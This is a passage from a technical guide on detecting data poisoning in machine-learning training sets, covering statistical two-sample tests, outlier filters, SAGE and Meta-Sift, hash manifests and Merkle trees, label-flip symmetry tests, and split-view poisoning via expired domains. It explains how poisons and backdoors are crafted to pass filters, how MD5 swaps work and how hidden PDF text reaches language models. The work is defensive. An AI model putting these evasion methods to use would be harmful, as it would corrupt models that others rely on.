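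Clean-label poisons normally pass a label audit, but an audit may catch an image altered so that its features resemble those of another class. If the audit's encoder responds to the alteration as the attacker's does, the image will have neighbours from the wrong class and may receive a high score. With a different encoder, an altered cat image may still have the features of an ordinary cat, which match its label. The attack emails used against SpamBayes are even harder for an audit to flag, because they really were spam.

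## Testing for injected samples against a trusted reference

The SpamBayes attack emails matched their labels, but they contained far more words from legitimate mail than ordinary spam does. A defender with a reference sample of n items can look for such differences in content by testing statistically whether the sample and a new batch of m items could have come from the same source.

The tests in this section usually ignore labels. An encoder first turns each item into numeric features, as in a label audit, because two-sample tests lose power when comparing thousands of raw pixels.

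### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a single feature. For any value z, let $F_{ref}(z)$ be the share of reference items whose feature is at most z, and $F_{new}(z)$ the same share in the new batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D=\max_z\,|F_{ref}(z)-F_{new}(z)|$$

For large samples, the p-value is approximately $2\exp\left(-2D^2\,nm/(n+m)\right)$. Suppose both samples have 1,000 items and the largest gap occurs at z = 0.4, where 62% of the reference items and 55% of the new ones fall at or below that value. Then D is 0.07 and the p-value is 0.015.

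An encoder with 32 features requires 32 such tests, so the owner applies the Bonferroni correction and raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/32 = 0.0016. The gap of 0.07 is then no longer significant. Although the correction divides the p-value threshold by 32, it raises the smallest significant gap only from 0.061 to 0.085.

The result is a verdict on the whole batch and a list of the features that differ. The test cannot detect changes in the relationships between features. For example, two features could always have the same sign in the reference sample and always have opposite signs in the new batch, even though each feature's own distribution is unchanged.

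### All features together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the complete feature lists. It needs a kernel, a formula that gives the similarity of two items. A common choice is $\kappa(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma)$, which equals 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ is usually the median distance between items in the two samples combined. With $x_i$ for reference items and $x'_i$ for new ones, the statistic is

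$$MMD^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity within the reference sample plus the average within the new batch, minus twice the average between the two. If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. If both samples come from the same source, items are on average as similar across the samples as within them, so the result is close to zero.

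To find out whether 0.12 is unusually large, the owner runs a permutation test:

1. Put all n + m items in one pool.
2. Divide the pool at random into groups of n and m, and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
4. Count the random divisions that gave at least 0.12, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

If four of the 999 random divisions reached 0.12, the value for the real division, the p-value is 0.005. The test works because, when nothing has changed, the real division into "reference" and "new" is equivalent to another random division. It can show that the batch as a whole has changed, but not which items are responsible. It is slow on large datasets because it compares pairs of items, and two samples of 10,000 items contain about 200 million pairs.

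### A classifier that tells new from old

The owner can also train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If it succeeds on items held out of its training, the samples differ.

1. Take equally many reference and new items, and divide each group into two halves.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves to predict whether an item is from the reference sample or the new batch.
3. Count its correct answers on the second halves.
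4. Use a binomial test to compare this count with the 50% expected from guessing.

With 1,000 held-out items, 540 correct answers give a p-value of about 0.01. Unlike the other two tests, this one also ranks the items, because the classifier gives each a probability of being new. The owner can inspect the items with the highest probabilities first.

### How well the tests work on ordinary changes

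In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the new batches in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating or zooming images, removing examples of one class, and adding small perturbations designed to fool a classifier. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images, and the batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%.

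The best method overall ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the outputs of an ordinary image classifier trained on separate data from the original source. The classifier outputs a probability for each of ten classes, so there were only ten features to test. The method extends a check for label shift that Lipton and colleagues proposed, and it also detected many changes that were not label shifts.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
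|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on classifier outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier that tells new from old | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Each figure is the share of altered batches that a method detected, averaged over all alterations. Detection rates for individual alterations varied widely. The best method almost always detected strong noise with 10,000 images but detected weak noise only 10% of the time.

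Detection also depended on how many images were altered. When all of them were, the best method detected 84% of the changes with 1,000 images. When 10% were, it detected 54% with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may work better when only a small share of images is altered. They do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks. Any method that reduces an image to a few features gives many different images the same features, so an attacker can change the images without changing what the test measures.

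### Why a small poison rate barely moves the result

Ten percent is a very high poison rate. To see what happens at lower rates, suppose that a share ε of the new batch is poison and that the rest comes from the same source as the reference sample. Ignoring chance variation, the new batch's distribution is then a mixture of the two:

$$F_{new}=(1-\varepsilon)F_{ref}+\varepsilon F_{poison}\quad\Rightarrow\quad F_{new}-F_{ref}=\varepsilon\,(F_{poison}-F_{ref})$$

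The difference in brackets cannot exceed 1, so poison can create a gap of at most ε, however much it differs from the clean data. The other two tests are limited in a similar way. The squared MMD is ε² times its value between purely clean and purely poisoned data, and the best possible classifier is right with probability at most (1 + ε)/2.

| Statistic | Poison rate 10% | Poison rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
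| Largest gap, D | At most 0.1 | At most 0.001 |
| Squared MMD, relative to a fully poisoned batch | 1/100 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | At most 55% | At most 50.05% |

Two clean samples of 50,000 items each produce a gap of more than 0.0086 by chance 5% of the time. That is almost nine times the largest gap a poison rate of 0.1% can cause. The alarm threshold falls to 0.001 only when each sample has about 3.7 million items. The binomial test needs about 3.8 million held-out items before an accuracy of 50.05% becomes significant. For all three tests, the number of items needed is proportional to 1/ε², so a poison rate ten times lower requires a hundred times as many. The five images that Chen and colleagues injected into their set of about 600,000 faces are far too few for these tests to detect.

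As with label counts, testing each delivery separately helps when the poison arrives all at once. If 50 of the 1,000 items in a delivery are poison, they can create a gap of up to 0.05 between the delivery and the reference. With a single feature and a large reference sample, the alarm threshold is about 0.043, so a test could detect the poison if it differed enough from the reference data.

The classifier's ranking can also reveal poisons that barely change its overall accuracy. Suppose 50 held-out poisons are so distinctive that the classifier ranks them above everything else. Its accuracy may still be hardly above 50%, but if the two samples were alike, the chance that the 50 highest-ranked items all came from the new sample would be about one in 10¹⁵. Methods that score individual items can therefore detect plainly unusual poisons even when they are a very small share of the data, provided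 that the features capture what is unusual about them.

### Tests with a secret key

An attacker who knows which test the owner uses can design data to pass it. In *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) show this with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every value in one sample with every value in the other:

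$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i>b_j]$$

If both samples come from the same source, $a_i$ is the larger value in about half of the pairs, so U is about nm/2. Cheng and colleagues drew a million values from a bell curve centred on zero and another million that were all either −15 or 15. The bell-curve values are larger than almost every −15 and smaller than almost every 15, so U is again about nm/2, and the p-value was 0.99 even though the samples are obviously different. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would have found a gap of about 0.5, but an attacker who expected that test would have prepared different data.

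Their remedy is to transform both samples with a secret random function before testing them. Squaring, for example, turns both −15 and 15 into 225, which is larger than almost any squared value from the bell curve, so the Mann-Whitney test detects the difference. The attacker doesn't know which function the owner will choose, so they cannot prepare for it.

One random function may happen to preserve the attacker's trick. Cubing does, because it leaves −15 and 15 on opposite sides of zero. Cheng and colleagues therefore apply several secret polynomials and combine the resulting p-values $p_1,\dots,p_\ell$ with Stouffer's method:

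$$Z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Nine p-values of 0.10, none of them convincing alone, give Z = 3.8 and a combined p-value of 0.00006. The formula assumes the p-values are independent, but those from nine transformations of the same data are not, so an owner would have to set the alarm threshold by running the procedure on clean data.

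In the experiments, the combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned samples, while honest samples were not noticeably affected. Each sample had only 50 values of a single feature, the clean data came from a standard normal distribution, and every value in the poisoned sample was poison. These results do not show that keyed tests would work on images, and the mixture calculation limits keyed tests as much as any other test on a whole batch.

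Whether the test detects an attack also depends on the functions it uses. When the attacker's values lie very far from zero, the highest power in the polynomial dominates, so a polynomial of even degree always exposes the attack and one of odd degree never does. Cheng and colleagues add that an attacker who can alternate between submitting data and querying the model may learn which samples the test accepted, which would weaken the protection the secret provides.

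### Filters that score each sample

An outlier filter scores each sample by how unusual it is and removes the highest-scoring ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied five common filters, each set to remove 5% of every class.

| Filter | A sample's score |
|---|---|
| Class average | Distance from the average of its class |
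| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Training loss in a model trained on all the data |
| Subspace | The part of its features outside the main directions in which the data vary |
| Neighbours | Distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

Such filters can work well against an attacker who ignores them. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks that chose poisoned samples purely for the damage to a linear classifier. These samples looked quite unlike genuine ones, so a filter prevented most of the damage. Simple label flips did less damage than these attacks when there was no filter, but they were much harder to detect because the content of a flipped sample is genuine.

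Koh and colleagues then designed poisoned data to pass the filters as well as do damage. With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The older attacks they tried did not get past the filters. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the models were linear classifiers.

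Part of Koh and colleagues' attack relied on filters that had learned what was normal from the poisoned data. Poisoned samples close to one another, for instance, count as each other's neighbours, so they do not look isolated. A filter that measures distances only to a trusted reference sample should not have this weakness. But a reference does not solve the rest of the problem. The poison hardly moved the class averages, and the attack was still effective when Koh and colleagues computed the filter's settings from clean data alone. Any fixed rule accepts some range of samples, and a capable attacker can search that range for the most harmful ones.

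*BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, by Li, Miller and colleagues, describes a method for owners without a trusted reference. It divides each class into groups of similar samples, then checks whether moving some of a group's samples to another class, or dissolving the group, describes the dataset better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) used for this comparison favours a close fit to the data and few parameters, so a group of cats labelled "dog" is likely to stand out. Samples that the method moves to another class count as poisoned. This suits poisons that resemble a different class from the one on their label. The method assumes that the attacker does not know about the defence, an assumption that Koh and colleagues showed to be important.

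### Learning from a few confirmed poisons

A defender who has already found some poison can search for more like it. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) trains standard classifiers to separate poisoned from clean images, using features from ImageBind, a public encoder. Gupta and Passerone used 10% to 50% of their data for training and evaluated the detectors on 176,200 images and three attacks. This approach is difficult in practice because few owners have thousands of confirmed poisons. Li and colleagues also warn that detectors trained on labelled anomalies may recognise only attacks similar to those they have seen.

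*SAGE*, a method that Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) designed for clean-label poisons, needs only 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. The encoder comes from training on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so the poison cannot influence it. Every other image receives the score

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

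where G is the set of verified images, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images i and j, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The score is a weighted share of poisons among the verified images, with similar images counting for more. *SAGE* removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. With τ = 13, each poison has $e^{13\times0.3}\approx49$ times the weight of a clean image. The score is 99/(99 + 20) = 0.83, so the image is removed. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, the score would be 0.27 and the image would be kept. The result depends heavily on τ, which is learned along with the encoder. The paper gives both 13.0 and 3.5 for what appear to be the same settings, and with 3.5 even the first image would be kept.

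Han and colleagues first tested three triggerless attacks, which make a model misclassify one chosen image. They ran each attack 20 times at each of three strengths, placing 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For every attack and strength, *SAGE* found an average of at least 480 poisons while removing less than 2% of the data. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of runs without a defence and in at most 5% with *SAGE*. With only 20 runs, 5% is a single success, and even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

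EPIC, a defence that looks for isolated samples during training, also held one of the attacks to between 5% and 10%. But it discarded about 20,000 images and found fewer than 100 of the 500 poisons. *SAGE* removed fewer than 900 images on average against the same attack. Models trained from scratch after *SAGE* were about five percentage points less accurate than those trained without a defence. Removing so few images is unlikely to explain this, and models trained after other defences had similar drops in accuracy, so the cause may lie in the training set-up.

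*SAGE* was less successful against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoor attacks, each altering 1% of the training images. The table shows how often images with the trigger still fooled the model. Activation clustering and SPECTRE are two of the defences tested against FLIP in the previous section.

| Backdoor attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
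|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% |

A backdoor that works 46% of the time is still dangerous. Another defence, FLARE, reduced all four success rates to about 10% or less, but its models classified only about half of ordinary images correctly.

The method also found fewer poisons on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, catching 126 of 250. The attack succeeded in two of 20 runs, down from six, which could be chance. When Han and colleagues drew the verified clean images at random instead of evenly from all classes, *SAGE* removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as before.

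Someone still has to find the two confirmed poisons. An expert checking random images would need to examine about 200 at a poison rate of 1% and about 2,000 at 0.1%, even without missing any. *SAGE* also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble those already found. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could make poisons more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective. They did not test the method against this or any other attacker who knew about it, or with a poison among the images verified as clean.

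### When the reference itself is poisoned

Mistakes in a trusted set can do serious harm. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) took five defences that rely on clean data and added some poisoned samples to that data.

| Defence | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poison added to trusted set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisons found | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% |
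| MNTD | Ability to recognise poisoned models (AUROC) | 0.999 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | Model accuracy | 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% |

The paper's summary states that less than 1% poison is enough to ruin all five methods. In its results, only I-BAU failed below 1%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, while Neural Cleanse and MW-Net tolerated more.

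An owner who picks the trusted set at random from the suspect data is likely to include some poison. At a poison rate of 1%, a random set of 100 samples is clean 37% of the time. A set of 1,000 has about the same chance of being clean at a rate of 0.1%.

Two-sample tests are less fragile because they respond to the difference in poison rate between the two samples. If the new batch contains 5% poison and the reference contains 1% of the same kind, the effect is the same as that of 4% poison against a clean reference. But if an attacker has poisoned the source at a steady rate since before the owner collected the reference, there is no difference to detect.

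Checking the trusted set by eye does not reliably remove poisoned samples. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional annotators from three labelling companies look for poisoned images in sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. Each annotator saw one set, and the sets covered 16 attacks. The annotators caught about 92% of flipped labels. When only the image content had changed, they missed more than 86% of the poisoned images, hardly better than the 90% that random guessing would miss. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

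At these rates, inspection would reduce the share of content-only poisons in such a set from 10% to about 9.5%. Flipped labels would fall to about 1%, but some of the defences in the table fail even at that level. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with larger ones.

Automatic selection of clean samples can be worse than picking at random. Zeng and colleagues tested a method that used a model trained on the poisoned data to build a typical image of each class, then chose the training images most similar to it. Against one backdoor attack, all 100 images it chose from the attacked class were poisoned.

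Their own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a division of the dataset such that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. If B is the part used for training and L is the loss, the aim is

$$\max_B\sum_{z\notin B}L(\theta_B,z),\qquad \theta_B=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)$$

Meta-Sift is based on the idea that a model trained on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. Trying every way of dividing the data is impossible, so the method gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually during training. It repeats this with different random settings, averages the weights, and selects the samples with the highest averages in each class. The method assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected sets were completely clean under a wide range of attacks.

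Finding a clean subset is much easier than finding all the poisoned samples. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift in reverse to remove the 1,000 samples it rated least likely to be clean, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned samples on average. A clean subset selected with Meta-Sift may also lack unusual clean samples, because these can cause large errors too. Later tests against that subset could wrongly flag such samples as poisoned.

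### Harmless differences

Testing against a clean reference can still raise an alarm when the new data differ for harmless reasons. Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a direct comparison of the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody had tampered with the images, and the difference did not affect classification.

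To judge whether a difference is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues take the items that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, have someone label them correctly, and check whether the existing model gets them right. In a dataset of objects photographed from all sides, the test flagged a batch showing them from behind, but the model still recognised them, so the change was harmless.

This check can be misleading for poisoning. A spam filter trained on clean data may recognise an attack email as spam, which would make the email look harmless, even though training on it causes the damage. The owner can still check whether an unusual number of the highest-ranked items came from one source, as with the labels that an audit flags.

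## Comparing a dataset with a verified snapshot

An owner who has a verified snapshot can find changes by comparing the dataset with it line by line, without a statistical test. This would reveal even the two flipped labels, out of 1,404, that Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues used to change a model's prediction. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes checks of this kind as an alternative to statistical detection, which produces false positives and false negatives. An exact comparison finds every change made since the snapshot, including harmless ones, but misses any made earlier.

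### Making and checking a list of hashes

The comparison requires only the snapshot's hashes and labels. Owners usually keep both in a manifest, a list with one line per sample.

1. Decide exactly which bytes to hash for each sample. This is its canonical form.
2. Give each sample a permanent identifier.
3. Write each sample's identifier, content hash and label on one line. Sort the lines by identifier and sign the finished list.
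4. Before training, check the signature and compute the hashes of the current data.
5. Match the old and new lines by identifier, and sort the differences by type.

| Identifier | Content hash | Label | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both lists | Same | Different | Relabelled |
| In both lists | Different | Same | Altered |
| In both lists | Different | Different | Altered and relabelled |
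| Only in the new list | – | – | Added |
| Only in the old list | – | – | Deleted |

The label has its own column because a single hash of the photograph and label together would not show which had changed. Row numbers are poor identifiers because deleting the first sample renumbers all the others. Content hashes are also poor identifiers, since an altered photograph gets a new hash and so looks like one deletion and one addition.

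A manifest is much smaller than the data. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes of the 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B would fill about 186 gigabytes. The downloaded images fill 240 terabytes, according to the PyPI documentation for *img2dataset*, a program for downloading such datasets.

The canonical form determines which changes alter the hash. Editing only an image file's description field changes the hash of the file but not the hash of the decoded pixels. For text, the owner has to standardize the character encoding and line endings, because otherwise the same text saved on a different operating system may get a different hash.

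The text displayed in a document may differ from the text that software extracts for a model to learn from. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies this mismatch in PDF files and shows that many extraction programs and language-model services are vulnerable to it. If someone verified the snapshot by reading the displayed pages, matching file hashes would only confirm that any hidden text is still there. Inspecting the extracted text and hashing both it and the original file is therefore safer.

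### Finding one changed sample with a Merkle tree

Comparing two manifests line by line takes N comparisons for N samples. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle described in 1979, finds a single change much faster. The bottom row contains the hashes of the samples. Each pair of neighbouring hashes is then joined and hashed again, which halves the number of hashes in the next row, until only one is left at the top. For samples 1 and 2, with H as the hash function,

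$$h_{1,2}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2)$$

where the double bar means writing one hash after the other. Changing any sample changes its own hash, every hash above it and the top hash, called the root.

Suppose a dataset has eight samples and sample 3 has changed. The two roots differ, so the owner compares the two hashes covering samples 1 to 4, which also differ. The two hashes covering samples 1 and 2 match, so the change must be in sample 3 or 4. The hash of sample 3 differs, which ends the search after three steps below the root. Each step halves the number of candidates, so the search takes about log₂N steps, or 20 for a million samples and 33 for LAION-5B. If several samples have changed, the owner follows each differing branch, which takes at most log₂N steps per changed sample.

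The tree speeds up the comparison but not the hashing, because computing today's root still requires reading all the data. The speedup matters most when the two copies are in different places and the owners exchange only hashes. A signed root also lets someone check a single sample. With a million samples, they can recompute the root from that sample and 20 other hashes, which total 640 bytes.

Both trees must have their samples in the same positions. Inserting a sample at the start shifts all the others and changes almost every hash above the bottom row. Adding new samples at the end and leaving a marker in place of each deleted one keeps the remaining samples in position.

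Dropbox, a file-storage service, uses a simpler structure with two levels. Dropbox's *Content Hash* describes splitting a file into 4-megabyte blocks, hashing each block with SHA-256, joining the hashes and hashing the result. Someone can use the final hash to tell whether the file has changed and, if they also kept the block hashes, which blocks to examine.

### What versioning tools record

Git, the most widely used version-control system, stores files in a tree of hashes. A folder's hash depends on the hashes of everything in it, and every saved version contains the top folder's hash, the previous version's hash, an author, a date and a message. Git handles large files poorly, so its LFS extension replaces each one with a short text file containing the original's SHA-256 hash and size. DVC, a tool for versioning datasets, does much the same with MD5, an older hash function. Croissant,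 a format for describing published datasets, has a field for the hash of each downloadable file.

These tools mostly work with whole files. If all 50,000 labels of a dataset are in one table, flipping one label changes the table's hash, and so does flipping 5,000. The owner still has to compare the two versions by identifier to see which labels changed.

*Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that damages image classifiers through barely visible changes to their training images, recommends keeping a clean canonical copy and comparing SHA-256 or SHA-512 hashes. MD5 is less safe because attackers can make two new files with the same hash. An attacker who supplies the original can prepare a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, deliver the harmless one for the snapshot, and swap them later. Nobody has a practical way to match the MD5 hash of a file that someone else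 made, so *Trainwreck* overstates what is known to be practical when it warns that an attacker may easily be able to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches that of the original.

### The relabelling table

In most datasets, some labels change between versions because people correct mistakes. The relabelling table helps distinguish these corrections from an attack. Each entry $n_{ij}$ is the number of samples that had label $i$ in the snapshot and have label $j$ now, excluding added and deleted samples.

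Suppose a dataset has 50,000 photographs in ten equal classes. A normal revision relabels about 40 photographs from "cat" to "dog" and about 40 from "dog" to "cat", but the latest revision relabeled 190 from "cat" to "dog" and 40 the other way. The table shows three classes, and no labels changed in the other seven.

| Label in the snapshot | Now cat | Now dog | Now deer | Total in the snapshot |
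|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4,798 | 190 | 12 | 5,000 |
| Dog | 40 | 4,952 | 8 | 5,000 |
| Deer | 12 | 8 | 4,980 | 5,000 |
| Total now | 4,850 | 5,150 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Bowker's test of symmetry, published in 1948, checks whether changes between each pair of classes are equally common in both directions. The formula in Stata's *symmetry*, a page from a statistics program's manual, is

$$T=\sum_{i<j}\frac{(n_{ij}-n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij}+n_{ji}}$$

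For cats and dogs alone, this gives (190 − 40)²/230, or about 98, with one degree of freedom. The p-value is below 10⁻²². For the whole table, the degrees of freedom are the number of class pairs, K(K − 1)/2, minus the number with no changes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and 42 have no changes here, which leaves three. The cat-deer and dog-deer corrections are equal in both directions and add nothing to the statistic, so the total is still about 98.

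An unpaired chi-squared test would miss these flips. It treats the old and new class counts as if they came from two separate batches, and gives an $X^2$ of 4.5, far below the alarm threshold of 16.9 for ten classes. The unpaired test allows for chance variation in which photographs each batch contains, and for a class of 5,000 the count has a standard deviation of 67 in each batch. The paired test doesn't need to allow for this variation because the photographs are the same. With 40 ordinary corrections in each direction, the paired test on "cat" and "dog" needs about 29 extra flips from "cat" to "dog" to detect them with 80% power, while the unpaired test needs about 280.

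The chi-squared approximation is poor when few labels have changed. If six labels changed from "cat" to "deer" and none changed back, Bowker's formula gives a p-value of 0.014. The exact version of the test treats each change as a coin toss, and the probability that six tosses all land the same way is 2/64, or 0.031. Stata recommends the exact test for sparse tables, but the test needs a lot of time and memory for large tables.

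### Changed totals, cycles and balanced flips

The Stuart-Maxwell test checks whether the class totals have changed. Let $d_i$ be the old total of class i minus its new total. The statistic is

$$T=d^{\top}V^{-1}d$$

The matrix V describes how much the differences vary by chance. Its diagonal entry for a class is the number of samples that left or joined that class, and its entry for a pair of classes is minus the number of samples that moved between them. The differences always add up to zero, so one class has to be left out before inverting V. In the example, leaving out deer gives

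$$d=\begin{pmatrix}150\\-150\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}254&-230\\-230&246\end{pmatrix},\qquad T=93.9$$

with K − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom for three classes. With only two classes, Bowker's test and the Stuart-Maxwell test are identical, and both are then known as McNemar's test. statsmodels, a Python library, describes the test of class totals as the more direct generalisation of McNemar's test to larger tables.

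Bowker's test and the Stuart-Maxwell test disagree when an attacker flips labels in a cycle, such as from class A to B, B to C, and C back to A. The table adds three attacks to the normal revision, which changes 120 labels in these three classes. The alarm thresholds are 7.8 for Bowker's test and 6.0 for the Stuart-Maxwell test.

| Extra flips | Bowker | Stuart-Maxwell | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
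| None | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 150 from cat to dog | 97.8 | 93.9 | 270 |
| 100 each from cat to dog, dog to deer and deer to cat | 222.4 | 0 | 420 |
| 150 from cat to dog and 150 from dog to cat | 0 | 0 | 420 |

Balanced flips pass both tests but still raise the number of changed labels. If revisions change 120 labels on average and corrections are independent, the standard deviation is about 11, so 420 changes is 27 standard deviations above the average. Real revisions vary more, because some are thorough and others are quick, so the owner needs the counts from several past revisions to know how much variation is normal. If every correction requires an approved request, the owner can do better by matching each changed label with a request and investigating those without one.

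Legitimate corrections are not always symmetric. Suppose the original annotators often mistook dogs for cats, so that 75% of cat-dog corrections normally go from "cat" to "dog". We would then expect 172.5 of the 230 corrections to go that way, with a standard deviation of 6.6. The observed 190 is still unusual, at 2.7 standard deviations above the expected number, but it is much less alarming because the test statistic falls from 98 to 7.

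### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets contain only captions and links, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on such datasets called split-view poisoning. When a web domain's registration expires, anyone can buy the domain and put new images at the old addresses. The published captions and links stay the same, but later users download different images from the ones the curators saw. The attacker can't change the captions, so they choose addresses whose captions suit the attack.

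To estimate the cost, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and ranked the expired ones by the number of images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, expired domains costing less than $1,000 accounted for 0.1% of its images, because collecting the links had taken almost a year.

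The researchers bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image 60% of the time, although only 0.00025% of the data was poisoned. Another version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter mistake a harmless image for an explicit one, worked more than 90% of the time.

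One proposed remedy is for curators to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image with its link. The download program hashes what it receives and discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack as long as the published list has not been falsified.

Websites also resize, crop and re-encode images, which changes the hashes. Conceptual Captions 3M is a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. Discarding the other 1.8 million would have removed 62% of the available images. A mismatch is also very weak evidence of an attack. If an attacker had replaced 0.01% of the 3.3 million images, about one mismatch in 5,500 would have been malicious.

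A perceptual hash, which aims to stay the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of the harmlessly changed images. But attackers can give a poisoned image the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful defence. When they searched for real attacks, they looked for domains whose images and owner had both changed. In the 2018 dataset, they found one such domain by comparing how similar the images looked. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M. A dataset owner could start by inspecting mismatches from domains where both the images and the domain's owner have changed.

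### Who publishes and checks hashes

Carlini and colleagues report that six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The organisation behind both datasets, LAION (2024), confirms that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 because of their study, but names MD5 and SHA-1 rather than SHA-256. LAION-5B had come out the year before, so if someone replaced an image between its release and March 2023, the replacement would have a matching hash.

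*DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images with a SHA-256 hash for each. The paper labels the hashes "Safeguard for data poisoning". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants the images has to collect them from the web. Three other large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study by Carlini and colleagues had no image hashes.

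Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. About three-quarters of the download requests in the study came from img2dataset, whose developers accepted a patch that adds verification. According to PyPI, the program computes SHA-256 hashes by default but compares them with the published ones only if the user turns on verification. The documentation suggests doing so for users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

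By default, the program also resizes images to 256 by 256 pixels and saves them as new JPEG files, but it stores the hash of the original download. The saved files therefore never match the published hashes. To detect later changes to them, the user has to make a second manifest after the download.

### The May 2025 guidance

The May 2025 information sheet on AI data security recommends much of this. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced it on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The issuers, which also include the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, wrote it mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

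The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that curators of datasets distributed as lists of links attach a hash to every item, and that users discard any item that doesn't match its hash. It also recommends that curators periodically download the data again and remove or flag items whose content has changed.

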